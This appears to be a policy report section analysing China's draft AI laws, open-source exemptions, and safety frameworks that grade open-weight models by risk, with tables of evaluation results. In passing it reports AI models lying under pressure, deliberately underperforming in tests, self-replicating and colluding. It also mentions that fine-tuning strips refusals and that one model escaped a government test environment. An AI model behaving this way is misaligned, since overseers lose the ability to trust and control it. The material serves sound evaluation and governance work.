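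Article 85 could cost providers more than any of this. A provider of ordinary AI is liable if it breached its obligations under the law and someone suffered harm. For critical AI, the burden of proof is reversed. If a system that controls a hospital's ventilators fails and injures a patient, the provider has to show that it did nothing wrong, and its yearly assessments and repair logs would be the obvious evidence. The patient does not have to prove fault, which would be very difficult without access to the provider's records. A company that had neglected Articles 51 to 57 would therefore struggle in court even if no regulator had ever fined it.

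For serious violations, Article 82 allows fines of up to 50 million yuan (about 7 million dollars) or 5% of the previous year's turnover, compared with the Model Law's 4%. Under Article 93, the authorities may reduce or waive penalties for a company that runs an effective compliance system, cooperates with investigators and corrects its mistakes.

All these duties begin after designation, which the draft does not require before release. The only check before release is Article 42, which applies to all AI under the law. Developers and providers must assess bias, effects on the public and individuals, ethics review and the adequacy of their safeguards before they provide a product. They must keep the report for at least three years, but they need not show it to anyone before release. This order is tolerable for a chatbot, because the company can still repair or suspend the service after designation.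 For published weights, the duties would begin only after copies were out of the developer's reach.

### Two exemptions for open source

Article 90 covers harm that people cause with products built on a foundation model. Its basic rule is that whoever developed, provided or used the derived product is liable. The provider of the underlying model is jointly and severally liable with them if it knew, or should have known, about illegal activity and failed to take necessary measures. A victim can then claim the whole loss from either party.

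Under the 2024 Scholars' Draft, the rule on joint liability "does not apply in cases where the foundation model is an open-source model". For example, if a laboratory learns that a start-up has built a tool for defrauding pensioners on its closed model and does not act, such as by cutting off the start-up's access, the pensioners can sue the laboratory for everything they lost. They could not do so if the start-up had downloaded an open model instead.

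The exemption is unconditional, so it protects a developer who knew about the fraud as well as one who could not have known. A developer who knew could still warn the public or take the weights off the platforms it controls, but Article 90 gives it no reason to. The article's second paragraph requires developers of foundation models to sign an agreement with those who build on them, covering permitted uses, the handling of risks and liability. It makes no exception for open source, although a standard licence would probably meet the requirement.

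Article 95 goes much further, excluding three things from the scope of the law: a natural person's use of AI for personal or family affairs, scientific research on AI, and "free and open-source AI". It leaves military AI to separate rules. The article does not mention size, capability or the critical category, and the draft does not define "free" or "open-source".

### A large free model under Articles 50 and 95

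A laboratory could train a model well above whatever level the authorities choose, publish the weights for free and see companies across China adopt it. The model would meet every criterion in Article 50, but the law would not apply to it under Article 95 because it is free and open-source.

Read literally, Article 95 takes precedence because it determines what the law covers, and a regulator can't designate a model under a law that does not apply to it. The laboratory would not have to carry out a yearly assessment or prepare an emergency plan. Article 77 would not apply either, however capable the model was.

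But the literal reading fits awkwardly with other parts of the draft. Article 19 commits the state to supporting open-source platforms, communities and projects, which would be strange in a law that does not apply to free open-source AI. Article 24 lets AI developers train on copyrighted works without permission under certain conditions, and the makers of free models would lose that benefit. Article 90's exemption would be mostly redundant, since it would protect only open-source models that were not free. And if "AI" in Article 95 means the model itself, a company such as DeepSeek, which publishes weights and also runs a free chatbot, could argue that the chatbot was also free and open-source AI. The chatbot would then fall under the Interim Measures but not the new law, which is meant to be the more important of the two.

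A regulator who wanted to cover the largest models could argue that special rules override general ones and that Article 62 calls for special supervision of critical AI. This argument is weak because the drafters could easily have added "except critical AI" to Article 95, which already has an open-ended heading and a short list. The European Union's AI Act, which several of the drafters discuss in the symposium, excludes models that pose systemic risk from its relief for open-source general-purpose models. Either the drafters meant to go further than the EU or they did not notice the gap.

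Han Xuzhi, the drafter who wrote about the scope of the law, offers a better solution. He argues that a law can regulate only human conduct, not technology itself, and he distinguishes three kinds of conduct: developing AI, providing it and using it. Pure research is an exception to the rules on development, private use is an exception to the rules on use, and the open-source exception covers only the *act of providing* AI on a free and open-source basis. This also makes the list in Article 95 more consistent, since "free and open-source AI" is the only entry that is not an activity.

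According to Han, a laboratory that publishes a large model is exempt as a provider but remains a developer. He wants the law to cover development whenever the product reaches third parties or the public, as a published model does. Applied to the table above, his distinction would exempt the laboratory from registration and the reversed burden of proof, because Articles 53 and 85 apply only to providers. It would still have to set up a security body, keep an emergency plan, and assess the model every year. If it sold access to the same model through an API, it would have all the duties of an ordinary provider for that service.

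This is the most coherent reading of the draft, but it rests on an explanation that one drafter, Han, wrote after the text came out, and his essay does not discuss critical AI. His reasons also point towards wider relief. He warns that extra obligations on providers of free open-source AI would damage the open-source ecosystem. The cost of yearly assessments would burden a laboratory whether it owed them as a provider or as a developer.

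The clash would also disappear if "open-source" had a strict meaning. Few developers of open-weight models publish their training data, and a court might decide that weights alone do not qualify. Article 50 would then apply in full to the largest models. But Article 90 uses the same word, so their developers would also become jointly liable for other people's misuse, which Han and Cheng both wanted to prevent. The drafters almost certainly meant the looser Chinese usage.

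Even under the strictest of these readings, a laboratory could assess its own dangerous model under Article 42, keep the report to itself and release the weights the same day. Any notice of designation would come later. Several of the duties would then be hard to carry out, since the laboratory could not tell unknown users about a newly discovered risk or interrupt copies running on their machines. A yearly assessment could still produce useful warnings for everyone running the model, but it could not make them stop using it.

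### The case for exempting open models

Han argues for exempting free open-source provision because providers of open models can't effectively control what others do with them, and because new duties would harm the open-source ecosystem, which is an important part of the AI industry. Cheng sees a related problem in the wider supply chain, where lawmakers tend to put liability on the company that offers a service even though it often has little control over the technology. Cheng therefore calls for a clear division of liability between foundation model providers and those who build on their models, and for an exemption for open-source models.

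Developers' lack of control over released models is a good argument against making them pay for a stranger's fraud, but a much weaker one against requiring an assessment before release, when the laboratory still has complete control. Han does not separate liability from assessment, and Article 95 as written removes both. The critical category was also meant for developers who can afford to comply. Cheng's essay argues for relief for small and medium-sized firms because equal treatment may favour large companies, and that reasoning doesn't apply to a company able to train one of the largest models in the country.

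The drafters could answer that large companies also choose whether to publish. If publishing weights brought heavy duties and little revenue, a company might keep its best models closed, and Chinese start-ups, universities and hospitals would lose access to them. Zhang's essay quotes Premier Li Qiang's remark to German business leaders in 2023 that failing to develop is the greatest insecurity, and describes China as a "leading chaser" in AI that should leave its industry room for error. She recommends excluding research and free open-source AI from the law and "at the same time" adding special regulation for critical AI, both to reduce the duties of ordinary developers. She does not address models that would fall under both the exemption and the critical category.

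The size criterion is also open to a practical objection. A senior engineer at the Chinese AI company Zhipu told Jamestown Foundation that publishing the weights of the most advanced models changes little, because most people lack the computing power to run them on a scale that would threaten national security. If that is right, Article 50 singles out the models that the fewest people can misuse. But Zhipu publishes such models and has an interest in how they are regulated. Criminal groups can also rent servers, and other developers can use a large model's output to train smaller ones that run on ordinary machines. Still, the argument is a reason not to make size the only criterion, since a small model specialised in finding software flaws could do more harm than a huge one that writes essays.

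### Zhang and He on responsible open-source innovation

Zhang returned to the subject in 2025 with He Jiaxin in "Legal Safeguards for Responsible Innovation in Open-Source Artificial Intelligence", published in the journal *Law-Based Society* (法治社会). Jamestown cites the article in the same note as Zhou's article on open models, as the work of another advocate of tiered regulation. This report relies on that one-line description, which gives no details of the article's argument.

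If the description is accurate, Zhang has moved away from a literal Article 95, which treats all open models alike. A tiered scheme would give some of them more duties than others. But Zhang and He don't necessarily want to bring back assessments for the most capable models. As with Zhou, the label would also fit a scheme that grades models by the developer's conduct or by use, with a free model facing stricter rules in a hospital than in a video game. Jamestown doesn't report which they propose, or whether the duties would begin before release.

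Zhang hinted at a middle position in her 2024 essay. She wrote that when someone builds on a foundation model, including an open-source one, the party making the derived use should bear legal liability, while the provider of the foundation model owes "a suitable duty of care". Article 90 imposes no such duty on open-source providers. If Zhang meant to include them, then two months after the draft appeared she was already asking for slightly more than it required.

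A duty of care can adjust to capability without tiers in the statute. A court could reasonably expect little from a student who publishes a small translation model. It could expect a laboratory that publishes a model able to write working attack code to test it for dangerous abilities before uploading it and to report the results publicly. Nobody would have to agree on a threshold in advance. But like the Supreme People's Court's guidance, the duty would take effect only in a lawsuit, so a laboratory would learn what was "suitable" from the judgment.

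Restoring the duties in the statute itself would take two changes. Article 95 would need an exception for critical AI, which could be a single clause. Article 53 would need to apply before publication, for example by requiring a developer to notify the authorities once a training run passed a set size. The second change would be harder to fit into the Scholars' Draft, because it would give the regulator a role before release that the draft leaves to permits under other laws.

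## Risk levels in Chinese safety frameworks

If developers have duties before they publish a model, they need a test they can apply before anyone uses it. The CASS model law relies on a regulator's list, and the Scholars' Draft refers to "a certain level" of size and use without defining it. Chinese safety frameworks, which are voluntary, come closer to providing a test. The official framework includes a model's intelligence among the factors that determine its risk. A separate framework from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI goes further, with thresholds for dangerous abilities and a release decision for each level of risk.

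### The official framework

National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260) writes many of China's technical standards for AI. In September 2025, it issued version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework jointly with the national computer emergency response centre, which led the drafting (etnet, *《人工智能安全治理框架》2.0版發布*, 2025). The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) oversees both bodies and guided work on the framework, which is not binding. The acknowledgments include Alibaba and Huawei (Sheehan and Singer, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

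Sheehan and Singer call it the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights. The drafters worried that a flaw in an open base model would spread to every product built on it. They also warned that open models make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models". The drafters' technical remedy is to strengthen the assessment of how flaws spread. Sheehan and Singer find this unsatisfying. Such assessment would not stop someone from downloading a sound model and retraining it for fraud.

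The framework also recommends that developers keep sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles out of training, a protection that remains when the model's weights are shared. It suggests circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations, but neither would work on a downloaded copy.

The fullest account of what TC260 asks of those who release models is in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Concordia AI wrote with the Chinese developer Z.AI, also known as Zhipu. According to the paper, TC260 advises model providers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, tell users about the risks and security responsibilities that come with a download, and specify prohibited uses. Tse and colleagues attribute this advice to version 2.0 of TC260's framework but cite version 3.0, so it may date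 only from September 2026. The advice does not restrict which models' weights a developer can publish, and a careful licence and a good information page would be enough to follow it.

Version 2.0 grades risk by the level of intelligence, the nature of the application and the scale of the application. Including the level of intelligence makes capability part of an official grading scheme, which neither of the expert bills clearly does. It is also the only factor a laboratory can know when it uploads weights. But Sheehan and Singer describe no scale or test for the level of intelligence, and they find the grading system high-level and "a bit bureaucratic". TC260 expects each sector's regulators to adapt the system. A hospital regulator could adapt it for diagnostic software more easily than anyone could for a general model.

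The missing detail may come through technical standards. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for categorising and grading AI risk. Sheehan and Singer think China is likely to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States. Four months after publishing version 1.0, TC260 mapped out the standards needed for it, and some of those on labelling AI-generated content were in force by October 2025.

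### Five levels in version 3.0

TC260 issued version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, again under the CAC's guidance, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The new version still sorts risks by origin. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) summarises the categories as risks within the technology, risks from its application, and the wider "derivative" risks that follow. Version 3.0 also puts more weight on grading risks and matching safeguards to the grade, according to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026).

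The South Korean news site OhmyNews gives more detail in two columns. One of them, *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고* (2026), says the new version has five risk levels, with detailed rules for each industry, but does not explain what separates the levels. It contrasts American proposals, which focus on how powerful a model is, with a Chinese approach that regulates what AI does. It describes the biggest structural change in version 3.0 as the separate listing of agents (AI systems that carry out tasks and use other software with little supervision) and physical AI, such as robots, among the risks of application. An appendix sets out how to manage the risks of agents.

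The other column, OhmyNews' *자기 진화하는 AI, 인류의 위협인가 공공재인가* (2026), says that version 3.0 has no legal force and no compliance deadline, but that the CAC uses it to classify risk in security assessments and consults it in filings under the Interim Measures. An agent with permission to operate other software would then face a much stricter review than a chatbot that only writes text. The column is not fully reliable, because it credits version 3.0 with introducing principles for trustworthy AI, which Sheehan and Singer had already found in version 2.0.

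If the claim about filing is right, the framework has some force over companies that offer services to the public in China, but still none over a laboratory that only uploads weights, since such a laboratory files nothing on Zhu Yue's reading.

Grading a model also requires testing it. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology support centre, told 央广网 (China National Radio's website) that China urgently needed regular professional testing to find contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of safety guardrails. Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, one of the drafting bodies, described a system that combines companies' own assessments with third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. Under that system, the developer would grade its model first, and a third party or regulator might then check the result.

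### "Responsible" open source at Shanghai Jiao Tong University

Academics who study open source have asked even less of developers. *Open-Source AI* (Jia, Zhao and colleagues, July 2025) sets out a five-point initiative for "responsible open-source AI", drafted by eight people from Shanghai Jiao Tong, Tsinghua and Beihang universities and Alibaba's research institute. The report names Shanghai's industry commission and internet regulator as guiding bodies but imposes no duties on anyone.

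The initiative calls for:

- research and publicity that keep the open-source spirit alive;
- reform of open-source governance in line with how the technology and industry develop;
- safety awareness as part of open-source culture, with communities largely governing themselves;
- training for people who know both AI and a particular industry;
- institutions that reward cooperation over competition.

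Only the third point concerns dangerous models. It includes a call to respond to the changing safety environment that open frontier models create, and to close gaps in safety capability. The report does not define a frontier model, ask for tests before release or suggest that any model should stay closed, so a developer could not cite it to justify withholding one. Among other things, it praises existing practices on open-source platforms, such as reviews of model content and third-party safety tests, but it proposes no graded version of them.

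A survey by Jia and colleagues suggests that open-source developers might accept more restrictions. It drew 1,136 valid responses between 14 and 19 July 2025 through ModelScope, the Chinese model-sharing platform, and its developer groups. These respondents were likely to favour open source, and 70% said they had joined the community because they believed AI should be open. Yet the obstacle they named most often was unknown safety risk, at 37%, compared with 23% for compliance risk. Of six suggested benefits of openness, improved safety had the least support, at 61%. Better control of safety risks was a reason to choose closed models for 43% of respondents and a reason to choose open ones for 32%. Jia and colleagues infer that the community worries more about uncertain dangers than about breaking clear rules. That would be an argument for clear rules, although they did not ask whether respondents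 would accept a limit on publishing.

### Yellow lines and red lines

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit research institute, and Concordia AI published version 1.0 of their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025 and version 2.0 a year later. They offer it as a model for developers to adopt voluntarily. Its four risk categories are misuse, accidents, loss of human control, and systemic risks from the wide use of AI across society.

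The framework has two kinds of threshold. A red line marks an outcome that the drafters consider unacceptable, such as "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents" (quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2025). A yellow line is an early warning that a model may be approaching such an outcome. The idea comes from *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), which proposed only basic testing for models below the yellow line and stricter assurance for more advanced ones.

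To place a yellow line, evaluators look for a realistic route to the red-line outcome. They consider where people would use the model (the deployment environment), who or what might cause harm (the threat source) and what the model can do that makes the harm possible (the enabling capability). For biology, they might consider an untrained person using an unmonitored model that can find mistakes in a laboratory procedure. Developers can test for that ability with question sets such as WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench.

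The result places the model in a green, yellow or red zone. Under version 1.0, developers may deploy a green-zone model routinely while continuing to monitor it. A yellow-zone model needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. For a red-zone model, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both until it has reduced the risk enough. The developer makes these decisions without needing a regulator's approval.

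### What the tests found

In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), Shanghai AI Laboratory applied the scheme to 18 models available by 10 July 2025 and found that none crossed a red line. Thirteen of the models had open weights, from developers including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Meta and Mistral, and the other five were closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

| Risk area | What the evaluators tested | Result |
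|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Finding hidden data on a server; turning a software flaw into a working attack unaided | All below the yellow line |
| Biological and chemical risks | Correcting laboratory procedures; hazardous knowledge and refusal to share it | Yellow zone not ruled out for most |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Changing the opinions of people or other models in conversation | Most in the yellow zone |
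| Deception and scheming | Lying under pressure; deliberately underperforming in tests | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Uncontrolled AI research | Secretly pursuing a different goal while developing AI | All below the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Copying itself to other machines without supervision | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Collusion | Several AI agents committing fraud together | No zone given |

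The evaluators wanted a more detailed study of possible threats in biology and chemistry before making a firmer claim. They also found that safety scores on cyber offence, persuasion and collusion gradually declined in newer models.

These results show a problem with applying the zones to open models. Most of the 18 models were in the yellow zone for persuasion, and only five of the 18 were closed, so several yellow-zone models must have had open weights. The prescribed response was controlled deployment, which is no longer possible once anyone can download the weights. Some of the biological and chemical scores also depend on whether a model refuses dangerous requests, and a user who has the weights can train the model to stop refusing.

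The evaluators also measured general ability, and these scores are relevant to the size criterion in the Scholars' Draft. The table gives scores out of 100 for six of the models. GPQA Diamond contains very hard science questions, AIME 2024 is a mathematics competition, GAIA tests multi-step tasks for an AI assistant, and USACO contains competitive programming problems.

| Model | Weights | Parameters | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2024 | GAIA | USACO |
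|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | Open | 685 billion | 69.7 | 86.7 | 50.3 | 47.9 |
| Llama-3.1-405b | Open | 405 billion | 54.4 | 30.0 | 12.1 | 6.5 |
| Qwen-3-32b | Open | 32 billion | 68.2 | 76.7 | 26.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen-3-8b | Open | 8 billion | 57.6 | 56.7 | 13.3 | 34.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Closed | Not published | 75.8 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 28.7 |
| o4-mini | Closed | Not published | 77.8 | 86.7 | 61.2 | 62.9 |

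Alibaba's Qwen-3-8b beat Meta's Llama-3.1-405b on all four tests with about a fiftieth of the parameters. A rule based on parameter count would have singled out the weaker model. Training compute might have been no better a guide, and a regulator would have had to test both models to find the more capable one. DeepSeek's open model matched o4-mini on the mathematics test but trailed it on the other three, so whether it counted as "frontier" depended on the test.

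Shanghai AI Laboratory updated its methods in February 2026 with version 1.5 of its test report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026). The report covers five areas of risk and adds 17 harder cyberattack scenarios and a method in which attacking and defending AI systems help to patch software flaws automatically. Even this version predates Kimi K3, so the 2025 finding that no model crossed the yellow line for cyber offence cannot be assumed to hold for the strongest open models now.

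### Lower thresholds for published weights

Tse and colleagues published their open-weight framework in November 2026 as a companion to version 2.0, and it deals directly with the problem of controlled deployment. The general framework relies in the yellow zone on checking users' identities, filtering what goes in and out of an API, and overseeing how people use the model. A developer loses all of these on publication. The companion keeps the red and yellow lines but changes the release decision:

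| Zone | Decision for an open-weight model |
|---|---|
| Green | Publish the full weights, with documentation and a way to collect reports of problems. The risk must remain acceptable even if someone strips out the safeguards. |
| Yellow | Restrict or stage the release, for example by giving access to vetted researchers first, or by offering an API while evaluation of the weights continues. |
| Red | Suspend or postpone publication and re-evaluate. If a published model turns out to belong here, platforms and other users must limit the damage. |

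Tse and colleagues also argue that open models should cross the thresholds at a lower level of capability. A company that keeps its model closed can assess it with filters and monitoring in place. A company that publishes the weights has to consider the most capability that a skilled and well-funded outsider could draw from them. Before release, it should attack its own model, for example by retraining it for harmful purposes and measuring how capable it becomes. A capability that would be acceptable behind an API could rule out publishing the weights.

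Tse and colleagues cite studies in which a few steps of further training removed a model's refusals. In other work, training a model on as few as ten unrelated examples undid leading methods for making it "unlearn" dangerous knowledge. Filtering dangerous material out of the original training data holds up much better, which supports TC260's advice on weapons data. However, a user can still supply the missing information through a search tool.

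The companion, which Zhipu co-wrote, partly supports the Zhipu engineer's view that few people have the computing power to misuse the largest models. It describes the risk at the frontier as concentrated among well-resourced groups, but adds that such a group can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result, so that everyone else can skip the difficult part.

Tse and colleagues accept lighter treatment for weaker models. Their yardstick is the best closed model in the world:

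- a release that exceeds it needs the most intensive evaluation, a third-party audit and continuing monitoring;
- a release that equals it needs standardised evaluation;
- a release well below it needs only simplified evaluation and self-governance by the industry and community.

They reason that a model adds little risk if people can already get the same abilities cheaply elsewhere. But they acknowledge that many small increases, each acceptable by itself, can add up to a large one, so they advise developers to review the thresholds periodically.

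Legislators could not simply copy this scheme into a bill. Tse and colleagues give no score at which a model changes zone, and they recommend an overall judgement that also considers how well society can withstand the harm. The same model could be too dangerous to publish one year and acceptable the next if hospitals and banks had improved their defences. This is sensible risk management, but it gives companies plenty of room to argue that they may publish. The companion also leaves out loss of control and systemic risks, on the ground that there is no substantial evidence that open release makes them worse.

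### Delayed weights at Z.AI and a new rule at DeepSeek

In August 2026, Z.AI staged the release of GLM-5.3 and delayed its weights, citing dual-use risks (the same abilities can serve both legitimate and harmful purposes). Vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings, and wider access and an API followed. Z.AI published the full weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations and release preparations. This sequence closely matches the yellow-zone rule, but the companion came out three months later and Z.AI helped write it, so the rule may describe the company's practice rather than have caused it. Tse and colleagues present GLM-5.3 as an illustration and do not claim that any framework caused the delay.

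DeepSeek has since gone further on paper. IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*, a Chinese technology news report from 3 December 2026, describes a new company policy that divides models into three levels by comparing them with rivals:

- **L1**: a model less capable than the strongest open-weight model. DeepSeek may offer it as a service and publish the weights.
- **L2**: a model that equals or exceeds the strongest open-weight model but falls short of the global frontier. Before any release it needs an analysis against the red lines, strict safeguards and explicit approval. Before publishing the weights, DeepSeek must also test the model without its guardrails and consider a staged release.
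- **L3**: a model at or beyond the global frontier. DeepSeek may not publish the weights unless it can show, and record internally, a sufficient safety margin between the remaining risk and the red lines.

DeepSeek's levels depend only on capability, and at L3 whoever wants to publish a model bears the burden of proof. Comparing a model with those of other companies is much easier than judging society's resilience, but the result depends on what those companies publish. If a rival published a stronger open model, DeepSeek could move its own model from L2 to L1 without making it any safer. General comparisons could also miss a model that is modest overall but unusually good at one dangerous task, such as finding software flaws. IT之家 does not name the benchmarks that DeepSeek would use.

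The policy binds only DeepSeek, which can rewrite it, whereas the negative list that Huang Li proposes would let the state decide. IT之家 says the policy could become a barrier to publishing stronger models in future and names no model that DeepSeek has withheld under it.

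## Zhang Huibin and Huang Li on limits to releasing weights

Two Chinese journal papers from 2026 discuss limits the state could set on publishing model weights. Zhang Huibin, a professor at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, and Xu Lei defend open weights as national strategy and favour graded rules for them. Huang Li proposes a government list of models whose weights nobody may publish because of what the models could help people do.

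### Why weights need their own rules

Zhang and Xu's *From Open-Source Code to Open Weights* (2026) begins with a technical difference between code and weights. Code is a set of instructions that programmers can read and a computer follows exactly, while weights only make some outputs more probable than others. A reviewer who suspects a program of copying passwords can search for the line that does it, but nobody can search a model's billions of weights for the ones that make it good at chemistry. Anyone who wants to know what a model can do has to run and test it.

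The difference also makes the legal idea of open source hard to apply to released weights. Lawyers wrote the classic open-source licences for code, so that anyone who received a program could study, change and redistribute it. A company that releases weights usually keeps its training data, so users can adjust the model but can't rebuild it. They also don't necessarily get unrestricted rights to modify or redistribute it, as Shivam (2026) points out in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*. Zhang and Xu conclude that releasing weights departs from the open-source spirit in both its legal character and its licence terms, and that the name "open source" no longer fits.

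It isn't even settled what kind of property weights are. Liao Huijiao (2026), a doctoral student in law at Tongji University, argues that model parameters should be protected as a separate form of property because companies invest heavily in producing them through machine training. Open-source licences rely on copyright, which normally protects what people write. If copyright doesn't cover weights, a licence that forbids users to make weapons with a model may be hard to enforce, and a government that wanted a binding ban would have to write it into law.

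The Jamestown Foundation cites pages 50 to 51 of Zhang and Xu's paper as an argument for tiered and classified regulation, but does not describe the tiers. The paper's abstract mentions neither a capability threshold nor a ban. It recommends coordinating legal regulation, infrastructure and community governance. The aim is to turn open weights into infrastructure that benefits everyone while keeping the technology independent and controllable. This advice would fit tiers based on capability, licence or use.

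### Open weights as a public good

Zhang and Xu's explanation of why China prefers open weights gives a better idea of how much restriction they could accept. They attribute the preference to three strategic considerations: spreading a technical ecosystem, defending security and sovereignty, and gaining an advantage from legal rules. The "intellectual spillover" from published models is meant to offset restrictions on computing power and help Chinese chipmakers adapt their products.

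According to Jamestown, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% of America's computing power and that it took four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia. When a laboratory publishes its weights, chipmakers can tune their hardware and software to the model directly, and developers elsewhere improve the model at their own expense. The legal advantage is that American law, as Zhang and Xu read it, treats uploading weights to a platform such as Hugging Face as publication. An American rule of January 2025 on exporting advanced model weights did not cover published weights, and Washington rescinded it before it took effect. Zhang and Xu therefore describe published Chinese models as a form of spillover that American regulators find hard to block.

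Jamestown quotes them as arguing that China should offer open weights to other countries as a "digital public good". Economists use "public good" for something that nobody can be excluded from using and that one person can use without leaving less for others. Published weights fit that definition well. Zhang and Xu say a country that adopts a free Chinese model would "naturally accept the technical standards and governance norms that come with it". They call this "using technology to carry rules" and consider it more persuasive than exporting rules alone.

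Tan, Cheng and Liu (2025), researchers at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, similarly recommend that China use the spread of open models to widen the export of its AI technology and rules. The second author, Cheng Ying, appears to be the drafter who argued for an open-source exemption in the Scholars' Draft.

Evidence supports the first half of the claim, that other countries adopt Chinese models. Developers have built more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen on Hugging Face, and Singapore's national AI programme based a recent model on it. The second half is much more doubtful. A little retraining can remove a model's refusals, so the norms that a Chinese developer trained into it are among the easiest parts to discard. Singapore can use Qwen without copying any Chinese regulation. Chip software, file formats and testing methods may last longer, because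 replacing them costs money.

Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, accepts that the strategy gives China influence but describes that influence as commercial dependency. In Sharma's account, China gives the weights away, sells the products around them and controls the resulting dependency, much as Huawei did with telecoms equipment. A Chinese paper, *China's Open-source Large AI Models and the Global Digital Divide* (2026), is also more cautious than Zhang and Xu. It credits models such as DeepSeek's with lowering the cost of access for poorer countries, but the dangers it lists include fragmented rules and the use of governance as an instrument of power. It recommends limited alignment of domestic and international law.

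If the strategy works, strict tiers would limit its benefits to China. Foreign governments will choose Chinese models only if the models are good, and a rule that withheld the strongest weights would leave China offering weaker ones. The loss would be small while closed American models were far ahead and few Chinese models reached the threshold, but it would grow as Chinese laboratories caught up.

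### Huang Li's list

Huang accepts that drawback for some models. Huang's paper, *Uncertainty Risk Governance of Open Source Large Models*, appeared in the journal *Science and Technology Management Research* in 2026, with support from a major project of the National Social Science Fund. The account below relies on Jamestown's one-sentence English summary, which may be less precise than Huang's Chinese text.

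The government would create a negative list for open-source models that carry national security risks. A developer could not publish a model's weights if:

- people could use the weights to work out how to synthesise the components of biological or chemical weapons; or
- people could use the published parameters to find system vulnerabilities.

Zhou Hui's 2024 article on open-source models had already recommended a negative list, clearer duties to manage risk and an international open-source AI alliance. The list in the CASS model law, which Zhou's group drafted, would require a permit even to develop a listed product. Huang's list, as Jamestown describes it, would apply only to publication, so a laboratory could still train and study a listed model and presumably sell access to it through an API.

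Other Chinese scholars share the worry behind the list. In March 2026 Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy published a collection of essays on the misuse of AI by terrorists, criminal groups and other non-state actors, after discussing the subject in Munich with the Brookings Institution and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue. *Ethical Governance Challenges of Open Source Models for Disruptive Technologies* (2025) treats AI together with synthetic biology and warns that openness speeds up innovation in both but also amplifies their dangers. It recommends "dynamic" grading of risk and shared responsibility for governance among developers, governments and others, a gentler remedy than Huang's.

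### What "could be used" requires

Many models could give some help to someone trying to make a chemical weapon, as could a university library. The word "components" makes the criterion broader still. Phosgene, for example, killed soldiers in the First World War and is now a raw material for plastics. A model with enough information about industrial chemistry to be useful in a factory will include some about such substances.

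The regulator would have to choose a standard of evidence, which would largely determine how many models the ban covers. It could ask a model questions about hazardous biology and chemistry. Such tests are cheap, but a good score does not prove that the model would help anyone in practice. A more demanding standard would require comparing two groups of people attempting a harmless task that resembles a step in making a weapon, one group with the model and the other with only textbooks and a search engine. If the first group did much better, the model would have helped. These experiments are slow and expensive, and a laboratory might release several models before one experiment was finished.

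Which models Huang's list would cover depends on the meaning of "could be used". If it means that evaluators cannot rule out a danger, the list would have covered most of the models in Shanghai AI Laboratory's 2025 tests, including some with open weights. If it means that somebody has demonstrated that a model gives serious help with a weapon, the list might have been empty.

A low score would not settle the matter either. *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk* (2025) argues that existing safety assessments underestimate the danger. They assume that making a biological weapon takes hands-on skill that cannot be learned from text, which the paper disputes. They also rely on benchmarks that miss how much a model can help people, including those who already have some expertise. This argument supports reading "could be used" broadly and requiring developers to show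 that their models are safe.

Fu, Jia and Peng (2026), writing in the Chinese journal *E-Government*, start from the opposite position. They hold that open-sourcing AI has created no "incremental risk", meaning no danger beyond what already exists, and that its value lies in making the technology accessible. They want to base regulation on incremental risk and stop treating open-source AI as a separate, fixed target of supervision.

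Their claim is too strong if applied to all open models, because users' ability to remove safeguards adds to the risk when a model has dangerous knowledge. But the concept involves asking whether a model gives people materially more help than they could already get elsewhere. Tse and colleagues also make this comparison, which Huang's criterion lacks.

### Whether coding ability is enough

The vulnerability criterion is ambiguous. "System vulnerabilities" probably refers to flaws in other people's software, which a model could find by searching the code. But Jamestown's wording, "whose published parameters could be used to find system vulnerabilities", could also refer to flaws in the model itself. An attacker with the weights can calculate which small changes to an input are most likely to make the model misbehave, then use those changes against products built on that model. This is possible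 with every open-weight model, so on that reading the exception would prevent any weights from being published.

On the more natural reading, ordinary coding ability would still be enough to fall under the ban, because finding mistakes is part of programming. Suppose a student asks a coding assistant what is wrong with the code for a login page. If the assistant replies that a visitor could type a database command into the password box, it has found a vulnerability. Programmers have used non-AI software to find such flaws for decades. A literal ban would therefore prevent companies from publishing nearly every good coding model, including small ones that run on a laptop.

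The criterion would make more sense if it applied to a later stage between finding a flaw and carrying out an attack. Recognising a familiar mistake in a short piece of code is much easier than discovering an unknown one in a large program that experts have already checked. Turning the flaw into working attack code takes more skill, and breaking into a real network without human help takes still more. Shanghai AI Laboratory tested these later stages in 2025 and found every model below the early-warning line, but Huang's wording would have covered most of those models.

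Models have become more capable since then. Ding and Anderson (2026) report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Moonshot's Kimi K3 broke out of a testing environment belonging to the British government's AI Security Institute. They also cite researchers at the security company CrowdStrike, who said in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. A ban on publishing weights would not have stopped those hackers if they used DeepSeek's own service, but if they ran their own copy, DeepSeek could not have cut them off.

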